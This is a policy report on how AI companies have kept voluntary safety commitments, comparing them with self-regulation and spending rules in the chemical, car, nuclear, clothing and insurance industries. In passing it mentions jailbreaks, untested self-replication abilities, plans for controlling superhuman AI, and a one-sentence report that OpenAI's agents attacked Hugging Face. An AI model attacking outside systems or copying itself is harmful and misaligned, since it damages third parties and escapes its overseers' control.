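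## How AI firms have kept their voluntary commitments

AI firms have kept some of their voluntary commitments, neglected others and weakened a few that became inconvenient. Nearly all of the evidence is about procedures.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough review is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, who scored 16 companies. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight commitments:

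- red-team their models
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- research the risks that AI poses to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

The White House described these commitments in three pages of general language, without defining success. Wang and colleagues therefore divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights are whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can access the weights.

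The researchers then searched everything the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it did what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
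| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was 52 per cent, according to the summary on the journal's website. The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent and its results give 53.3 per cent, but the 16 individual scores average 52.5 per cent, which is closest to the journal's figure.

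The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The results section gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which is higher than the individual scores can produce. Some of the eleven train few models of their own, so the commitment made little sense for them. Meta, which also scored zero, published the weights of its main models for anyone to download.

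The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. But half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and mostly got these points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, while those that joined in September 2023 averaged less than 45 per cent. Joining early may have made companies more careful, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores are little help in judging whether the commitments changed what companies did.

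Only one indicator, whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, came close to measuring safety investment. A company could meet it by showing that it gave these teams adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met it, both on the basis of authority, not resources. OpenAI did not, despite its high overall score. Its disputed promise of 20 per cent of its compute did not affect the score because it was not one of the eight commitments.

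### Why disclosure is not conduct

Wang and colleagues gave a score of zero when they found no adequate published evidence, so a company could score zero on a promise it had kept. The companies had agreed to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to say little about how they protect their model weights.

Later evidence suggests that some of the companies that scored zero had security measures they hadn't disclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. Eight described how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that the index had prompted. The two studies cover different sets of companies, and some firms may have improved their security in the meantime, although a company can describe an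 existing security programme much faster than it can build a new one.

A company can also score well despite behaving badly. OpenAI met all three indicators on red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This is one person's account, but it describes events inside the company that published documents may leave out.

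Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good steps even when their other actions worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation.

Rivals should therefore be careful about using these scores to decide whether to keep cooperating. A firm that retaliated against every low score would punish some companies for secrecy, and it might trust others only because they document their work well.

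### How the companies responded

Many of the companies published accounts of how they had kept their promises, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that these covered its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments and what the company has done about it.

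The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories in December 2024 for written accounts of their progress. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments". The reply mentions red-teaming, work with outside experts on biological and nuclear risks, and invisible watermarks on AI-generated images and video. It gives no amount for the investment. It describes at length how Amazon protects customers' data but does not mention model weights.

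Google replied to the commitments one by one. On model weights, it pointed to its general security framework and central security teams. Unusually, it also gave a figure, reporting that the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic partners had set up a fund for independent safety research with an initial $10 million. Because several donors contributed, the figure is weak evidence of how much Google itself invested in safety.

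The wording of the commitments left companies considerable room in how they met them. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the companies had promised rewards for finding flaws, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Stein-Perlman also said that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments mentioned. Meta confirmed that it had no specific test for this but said it tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

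### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Firms that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, which inspired the Seoul commitments, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

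*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Z.ai and the French developer Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Failure to publish is about the easiest kind of breach to detect, yet no government or rival appears to have penalized the companies for it.

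The published safety frameworks were often weak. Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The reviewers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but calculate that a company could reach 54 per cent just by copying its peers' best practices. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

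AI firms have kept their promise to publish safety frameworks better than their promise to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published frameworks, as they promised in Seoul. Their pledges to pause unilaterally could have cost them the most, and by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic revised its pause policy that February.

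### Who signed the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI attracted most of the large Western developers in the summer of 2025.

| Decision | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 others |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |

Meta did not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the EU AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, did not sign either.

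Whether a company signed the code is a weak predictor of its other safety practices. Mistral signed all of it and xAI signed the safety chapter, but both received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Meta refused to sign and came fourth out of nine. Mistral may have given European regulators unpublished documents, in which case its public record would understate its compliance. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their rules for users.

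### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Staff at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety tests and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they thought right, and the institute averaged their grades.

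| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

Four companies fell in the index and only Meta rose. Some of this may be due to changes in the index, which gained a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about it.

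The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a D+. The reviewers saw their evidence weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack did not affect any grade.

This index comes closer to measuring conduct than the White House study does, because it includes test results, incidents and investigative journalism. But the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim. Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism that a rival would avoid by doing the same thing and keeping quiet. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI disclosed when outside tests took place relative to its own use of a new model, and the reviewers criticised it because the tests finished only after a period of broad internal use.

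The institute chose the indicators, and some reflect its positions. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are two of the 37 indicators, so they probably don't change the ranking much, but a company could lose points on the first for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

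The institute assessed safety frameworks using criteria and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Schaffelder and colleagues work. Both reviews rank Anthropic's framework first, but they are not independent.

### The fall in transparency

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in its first edition in 2023. Companies get one point for each of 100 facts they disclose about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it.

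Part of the fall reflects changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new. Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also added companies that disclose little, including xAI, which scored 14. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution in comparing the two years.

The number of companies that submitted their own reports also fell from 14 to 7. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six others, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they can publish new information in them.

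Companies that appeared in both editions also lost points, so newcomers can't account for the whole fall. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta submitted a report in 2025, so its drop was not due to a refusal to take part. The new questions could account for some of these losses. The clearest evidence of a real decline is a company no longer publishing information it used to disclose. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the compute and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

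Results also depend heavily on what researchers ask. IBM met only 53 per cent of the White House indicators but scored 95 in the transparency index, the highest score in its history. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the index covers all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

One of the new indicators is directly relevant to spending pledges. It covers how a company divides its compute among the teams that build and release its main model. IBM, DeepSeek and Writer, which makes AI tools for businesses, disclosed this. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute indicators.

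### Vague wording, missing checks and changed incentives

Companies may have kept their commitments unevenly because the wording was vague, nobody checked, or their incentives changed. The data can partly separate these explanations.

Vague wording makes a breach harder to establish. The two researchers who scored each White House indicator agreed 76 per cent of the time, while scorers for the 2025 transparency index, who used detailed definitions written in advance, agreed 89 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different questions, but it suggests that precise terms reduce disputes.

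However, vagueness can't explain most of the differences between companies, because all 16 signed nearly the same text and their scores ranged from 13 to 83 per cent. Companies also didn't always do well where the wording was concrete. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, although that is a fairly specific promise.

The effect of missing checks is harder to measure. The White House set up no system to monitor any of the eight commitments, so researchers can't compare monitored commitments with unmonitored ones. The transparency index provides some indirect evidence. The index's researchers showed each company its draft scores, and the average score rose by almost 10 points after companies corrected or added information. Companies evidently disclose more when somebody asks, but this doesn't show that they behave better. To find out, researchers would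 have to audit a random selection of companies or commitments, much as Duflo and colleagues did with factories in Gujarat.

Changed incentives best explain why companies retreated from their promises to pause. Vague wording and weak outside checks cannot explain the timing, because these promises were clearer than most and the checks were weak both before and after companies revised the promises. Some companies also explicitly tied their new, weaker promises to what competitors do.

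Politics changed as well as competition. President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, although the White House commitments stayed in place. Companies may have concluded that the government no longer cared much whether they kept their promises. The available data can't separate the effects of this political change from those of commercial pressure, because the White House study covers a single point in time, and the transparency index, which covers several years, replaced most of its questions at the point where a comparison would have been useful.

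### From voluntary promises to law

Supporters argue that voluntary commitments spread good practices and give lawmakers something to copy. Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments let policymakers try out possible rules faster than they could pass a law. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president at Amazon, said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with governments around the world.

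Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice becoming law. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted theirs in 2023, the Seoul commitments called for 20 companies to do the same, and 12 had published one by late 2025. California's SB 53 made frameworks a legal duty when it took effect in January 2026, less than three years after the first ones were adopted. Lawmakers would probably have found it harder to require frameworks if none had existed.

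The voluntary commitments did not necessarily cause the laws that followed them. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. Laws can also influence what companies do voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some apparently voluntary progress may therefore be preparation for rules the companies expected.

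The company practices that lawmakers have copied are mainly written policies, tests and reports. For spending pledges to follow the same route, a few companies would need to publish what they spend on safety and how they count it, so that lawmakers had a working example.

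## Voluntary programmes and spending rules in other industries

Voluntary programmes in older industries have run long enough for researchers to compare what firms promised with what they did. The four in the table below differ in who checks the firms and what happens to those that fall short. None sets a safety budget, but two laws, one in India and one in the United States, fix a share of spending for other purposes.

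| Programme | Firms | Who checks | Sanction | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, from 1989 | About 180 | The firms themselves, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Members compared with non-members | No faster cut in pollution, mixed results on accidents |
| European carmakers' carbon dioxide agreement, 1998 | About ten, plus Japanese and Korean makers | Public authorities | Threat of a law | Before and after | Missed its target |
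| INPO, US nuclear industry, from 1979 | Every operator, around 50 at first | Peer inspectors | Embarrassment, insurance costs, a report to the regulator | Before and after, case studies | Safety improved, cause uncertain |
| Bangladesh Accord, clothing industry, from 2013 | More than 200 brands | Independent engineers | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Inspection records | Most hazards repaired |

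### A chemical industry code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the industry's reputation was falling. Every member had to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes committed firms to procedures, such as running a waste-reduction programme, but each firm chose its own target for reducing waste and could comply by using less office paper.

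King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a programme with little enforcement. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a firm for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox could test the programme because US law requires plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to a public register. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996:

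1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.
3. They averaged the results for each firm and compared how much members and non-members improved from year to year.

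Responsible Care members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, and they improved no faster after joining. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The evidence that the programme did harm is therefore weak. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so before-and-after figures alone could have made the programme look like a success.

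A membership badge can attract firms with something to hide, which economists call adverse selection. Members can also make less effort once the badge protects them, which is a form of moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, counts both among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

The programme may still have given the firms the protection they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A voluntary programme can apparently protect an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner, so calmer investors would be poor evidence that an AI accord was improving safety.

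### What outside certification added

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. According to Quality Digest, the new rules required outside certifiers to examine each member's headquarters and plants, and required members to publish performance data. Certification became mandatory from 2005. It established that a firm had a suitable management system but did not limit how much the firm could pollute.

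Two studies compared members with other chemical firms before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Certification may have had effects too small to detect, but it clearly did not greatly improve the programme's results.

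The White House Accord sets no standard for its external auditors, so they too could end up checking little more than whether a firm's controls exist.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found a more favourable result for the years before certification. They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and concluded that membership prevented accidents. The size of the estimate depended on how they accounted for firms choosing whether to join. When they matched members with similar non-members, membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. When they used regulators' pressure over pollution to predict which firms would join, the estimate rose to 2.99, a 69 per cent reduction in accidents. That pressure may well also make firms more careful about accidents, in which case the larger estimate would be wrong.

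Members may have had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. If AI firms respond in the same way, industry forums will do more to spread protection against outages and theft than against harm to outsiders.

### A shared target for European carmakers

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars they sold in the European Union from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. This was conditional cooperation, because they made the promise on the understanding that foreign competitors would do something similar. The Japanese and Korean makers soon accepted the same target for 2009.

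Anyone could follow the industry's progress, because governments collected the official test results of newly registered cars and the European Commission published the averages. But the target applied to the association as a whole, and its members did not publish how they would divide the work. When progress slowed, nobody could identify a particular firm that had broken its promise. The only sanction was the Commission's threat to propose a law.

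By 2008 the average had fallen to about 154 grams, a drop of roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut. The following year the EU adopted a law that gave each manufacturer its own target, aimed for an average of 130 grams by 2015, and introduced fines that eventually reached €95 per car for every gram above the target. At that rate, a firm that sold a million cars and missed its target by 5 grams would owe €475 million. The average reached about 120 grams in 2015.

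Emissions therefore fell by about 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary agreement and by nearly 5 grams a year afterwards. The law was probably an important reason, but fuel prices and national car taxes also changed, and there was no comparison group of carmakers outside both arrangements. Some of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. In 2001 cars' emissions on the road were less than 10 per cent above their official test results, but by 2015 the gap had grown to about 40 per cent, partly because manufacturers had learned to do well in the test.

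A joint AI pledge could fail the way ACEA's did. If five firms of equal size promised to spend an average of 10 per cent of their compute on safety, and three spent 13 per cent while two spent 5 per cent, the average would be 9.8 per cent. The two low spenders could then describe the result as a narrow miss by the whole industry. A rival deciding whether to keep cooperating needs a separate target and figure for each firm.

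### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. American utilities founded it in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO covers both procedures and results. Roughly every two years, it sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to watch how each plant's operators work, and then it grades the plant. It keeps the report confidential but discusses the grades with the companies' chief executives, who can see which of them is doing worst. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets them.

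If these pressures fail, INPO can turn to the government's safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by more than two-thirds during the 1980s. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But every American operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer firms than the chemical industry, that regulation limited competition between utilities, and that the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

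Utilities also had a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Under US law, if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the operator's insurance, every reactor owner has to pay part of the rest. The maximum is now more than $100 million per reactor.

AI firms could copy this arrangement. Suppose an accident at one of five firms causes 1,000 in damage, and the firm's own insurance covers 100. If the five split the remaining 900 equally, each owes 180, which gives each a good reason to pay for inspections of its rivals. However, the other four firms then pay 720 of the careless firm's bill, so shared liability could make firms less careful unless those with poor inspection results paid more.

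INPO's timetable would be harder to copy. A utility that expects to run a reactor for 40 years has plenty to lose from a bad report two years from now. In the earlier game with five firms, a two-year detection lag deters cheating only if firms think the chance of the race ending in any quarter is at most about 11 per cent.

### A binding contract for clothing brands

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (unrelated to the White House Accord) was a voluntary commitment that firms turned into an enforceable contract. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. More than 200 clothing brands, many of them European, then signed the five-year agreement with two international trade union federations. It covered about 1,600 factories.

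Independent engineers inspected the factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards and published what they found. The brands paid for this through fees based on how much they bought from Bangladesh. If a factory refused to make repairs, the brands had to stop ordering from it. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. The unions brought two cases, and both ended in settlements. In one, a brand agreed to pay more than $2 million, mostly for repairs.

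By 2018, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections. This figure comes from the programme's own records and measures repairs, not injuries prevented. Factories that closed or lost their orders may also have dropped out of the records, which would make the repair rate look better. The inspections did not yet cover boilers in 2017, when a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory in the programme.

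AI firms have no equivalent of the unions, which had a right to enforce the agreement and no interest in weakening one brand to help another. A pledge could give that right to an independent research charity, which could ask an arbitrator to make a firm spend the rest of what it had pledged. This would work better for a spending pledge than for a promise to build safe models, because experts still disagree about how to show that a model is dangerous, whereas an engineer can show that a column is too weak to hold up a floor.

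### How India's floor became a ceiling

India's Companies Act of 2013 is one of the closest precedents for a compulsory safety budget, although the money goes to corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes education, health and the environment. Companies above a certain size or profit must spend at least 2 per cent of their average profit over the previous three years on CSR. When the rule took effect, in the financial year that ended in March 2015, a company that spent less only had to explain why. India has since tightened the rule so that companies can't simply keep the unspent money.

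Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared companies above and below the thresholds. The share reporting any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points more among companies the law covered than among the others. Some of the increase may reflect existing spending that most companies had not previously had to disclose.

The 100 largest listed companies did have to disclose their spending the year before. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of them.

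| | Companies already spending 2% or more | Companies spending less than 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 45 |
| Average share of profit, year before the rule | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Average share of profit, first year of the rule | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Total spending, year before | 16.4 billion rupees | 14.1 billion rupees |
| Total spending, first year | 13.0 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |

Total spending rose by about 16 per cent. But the ten generous companies cut theirs by about a fifth, which offset 40 per cent of the increase at the others. After the rule took effect, a large group of companies spent almost exactly 2 per cent.

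Unusually high and low spenders often move towards the average anyway. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at companies that had spent between 1 and 2 per cent, which was already more than the typical company in the sample. If spending had just been returning to the average, these companies should have cut it. They raised it by about 0.4 percentage points instead, so companies above and below 2 per cent were probably responding to the figure in the law. The sample is small, though, and every large company was subject to the rule, so there was no comparison group.

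Dharmapala and Khanna offer several explanations for the cuts. A company that spent 4 per cent when others spent nothing stood out as unusually responsible. Once everyone spent 2 per cent, it might have needed to spend 8 to stand out as much, and might have decided this wasn't worth the money. Managers may also have taken the figure in the law as the right amount to spend, or lost enthusiasm for spending that was no longer voluntary. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

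All of them could apply to a safety budget. Anthropic, for example, recruits staff partly on its reputation for responsibility, which would be worth less if the law made every developer look equally responsible.

With so few AI firms, the effect on total spending would depend heavily on which firms are largest. For example, two careful firms might spend 8 per cent of their compute on safety and three others 2 per cent, until a law sets a floor of 5 per cent and all five settle there. If the firms are the same size, total safety compute rises by 14 per cent. If each careful firm is three times as large as each of the others, the total falls by 17 per cent.

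A law could forbid firms above the floor from cutting their share, but firms that expected the law would then have a reason to keep their spending low before it took effect. Publishing each firm's exact share might work better, because a firm that spends 8 per cent could still distinguish itself from one that spends 5. Publication doesn't guarantee this, since the large Indian companies also had to disclose their spending.

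India's formula would also work badly for AI. A developer that makes no profit would owe nothing. Using a three-year average of compute spending instead of profit would be little better for a firm that triples its compute every year. If the firm used 1, 3 and 9 units in the past three years and uses 27 this year, 10 per cent of the average is 0.43 units, or 1.6 per cent of its current compute.

### How US insurers met a ratio by raising costs

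Since 2011, US law has required health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical claims. The minimum is 80 per cent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 per cent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. Under the 80 per cent minimum, for instance, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims owes them $1. Congress intended the rule to lower premiums.

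Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, point out that the rule limits an insurer's profit as a share of premiums but not in dollars. An insurer that collects $100 and pays $70 in claims has four ways to comply:

| Response | Premiums | Claims | Left for running costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower its premiums | $87.50 | $70 | $17.50 |
| Refund $10 | $100 | $70 | $20 |
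| Let claims rise | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Raise both | $110 | $88 | $22 |

Lowering premiums leaves the insurer with the least money, unless it attracts many new customers. Refunding $10 leaves it with as much as paying $10 more in claims, but the higher claims may come from more generous cover that customers like. The insurer can also save money by negotiating less hard with hospitals, because below the 80 per cent line it would pay for the negotiation but have to pass the savings on to its customers.

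Cicala and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers whose average ratio in the five years before the rule was below the minimum with insurers that already complied. In the individual market, the low-ratio insurers' claims rose by about 7 per cent relative to the others', and by about 11 per cent in the third year. Premiums showed no lasting change. Claims rose by about 2 per cent in the employer market, where insurers were closer to the minimum, but that estimate is imprecise.

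Relabelling seems to explain little of the increase. Insurers could count some spending on quality improvement as claims, but it came to only about 1 per cent of premiums. Their administrative costs appear to have fallen, which fits the theory that they put less effort into controlling claims. Other health reforms took effect around the same time and may have affected the two groups differently. Cicala and colleagues also can't tell whether patients were worse off, because some of the extra money may have bought useful care.

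A safety ratio would create a similar incentive. Consider an AI firm that uses 95 units of compute for capabilities research and 5 for safety, and promises to raise safety's share to 10 per cent. It could cut capabilities research to 45 units, but it would give up far less by raising safety compute to 10.6. The pledge is meant to produce that increase, provided that the extra compute goes to useful research. But the firm would also have less reason to use safety compute efficiently. If its engineers found a way to run the same safety experiments with half the compute, the firm would miss its target unless it ran more of them. An auditor could look for such inefficiency by comparing how the firm's safety and capabilities teams run similar jobs.

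The refund is worth copying because it grows with the shortfall and regulators don't have to prove that the insurer meant to break the rule. Insurers refunded more than $1 billion for 2011. An AI firm could agree in advance to pay any shortfall in its safety spending to outside safety researchers.

Earlier state laws lacked such a mechanism. Before 2011, 29 states had some rule on the share of premiums that insurers spent on claims. In states that set the minimum at 75 per cent or more for individual policies, over 40 per cent of coverage still fell short in 2010. Regulators had often approved premiums based on insurers' predicted costs and never checked the actual costs. A board-approved safety budget is likewise only a prediction of what the firm will spend, which somebody would have to check against its actual spending.

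### How closely these industries resemble AI

| | Number of firms | Speed of change | How easily outsiders can measure the harm | Is there a race for the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A handful | Months | Poorly | Yes |
| Responsible Care | About 180 | Years | Well for emissions | No |
| Carmakers | About ten | Years | Well in the laboratory, less well on the road | No, ordinary competition |
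| INPO | Around 50 | Decades | Partly, from shutdowns and other faults | No, little competition |
| Bangladesh Accord | More than 200 brands | Years | Fairly well for building hazards | No, competition on price |
| India's 2 per cent rule | Thousands | Years | Not applicable, the rule concerns spending | No |
| US health insurers | Hundreds, but few in some states | Years | Not applicable, the rule concerns spending | No |

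There are so few AI firms that inspectors could visit all of them several times a year, which would have been impossible with 1,600 clothing factories. But the carmakers were also few and still missed their target, so having few firms doesn't help much if nobody knows which one is falling behind.

The most important difference between these industries and AI is that AI firms are racing for the lead. A utility that told another how to prevent a meltdown lost no customers, and a clothing brand that paid for fire doors did not risk falling permanently behind its competitors. Penalties that were adequate in these industries may therefore be too weak for AI.

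Detailed rules go out of date when an industry changes fast. The EU kept the same official emissions test for years, which gave carmakers time to learn how to exploit it. An AI test could become obsolete within months. Uncertain harm also makes it hard to tell when a programme is failing. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, but they could do so only because a separate law made plants report their emissions. AI has no comparable public record of harm or of safety spending, so a failing programme could look successful for a long time.

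This makes spending rules more attractive for AI than for most industries, because outsiders can measure compute even where they can't measure danger. The Indian and American results suggest that firms respond to a required share, and that they aim for the number in the rule and meet it in whatever way suits them best.

### What the successful programmes have in common

Three features recur in the arrangements with better results. Someone other than the competing firms, whether the NRC, an arbitrator or the European Commission, could impose serious penalties. Inspectors or regulators examined plants, factories and cars as well as paperwork. Each firm also had its own obligations, so a good industry average didn't excuse its failure to meet them.

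King's own list, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, is similar. He finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often with the help of third parties. He adds that they have forums for revising the rules, which would matter a great deal in AI. Third-party checks are not enough without the other features, since Responsible Care introduced them with no detectable effect. By this standard, the effectiveness of the self-regulatory body that Hassabis proposed for AI would depend heavily on whether the government backed it.

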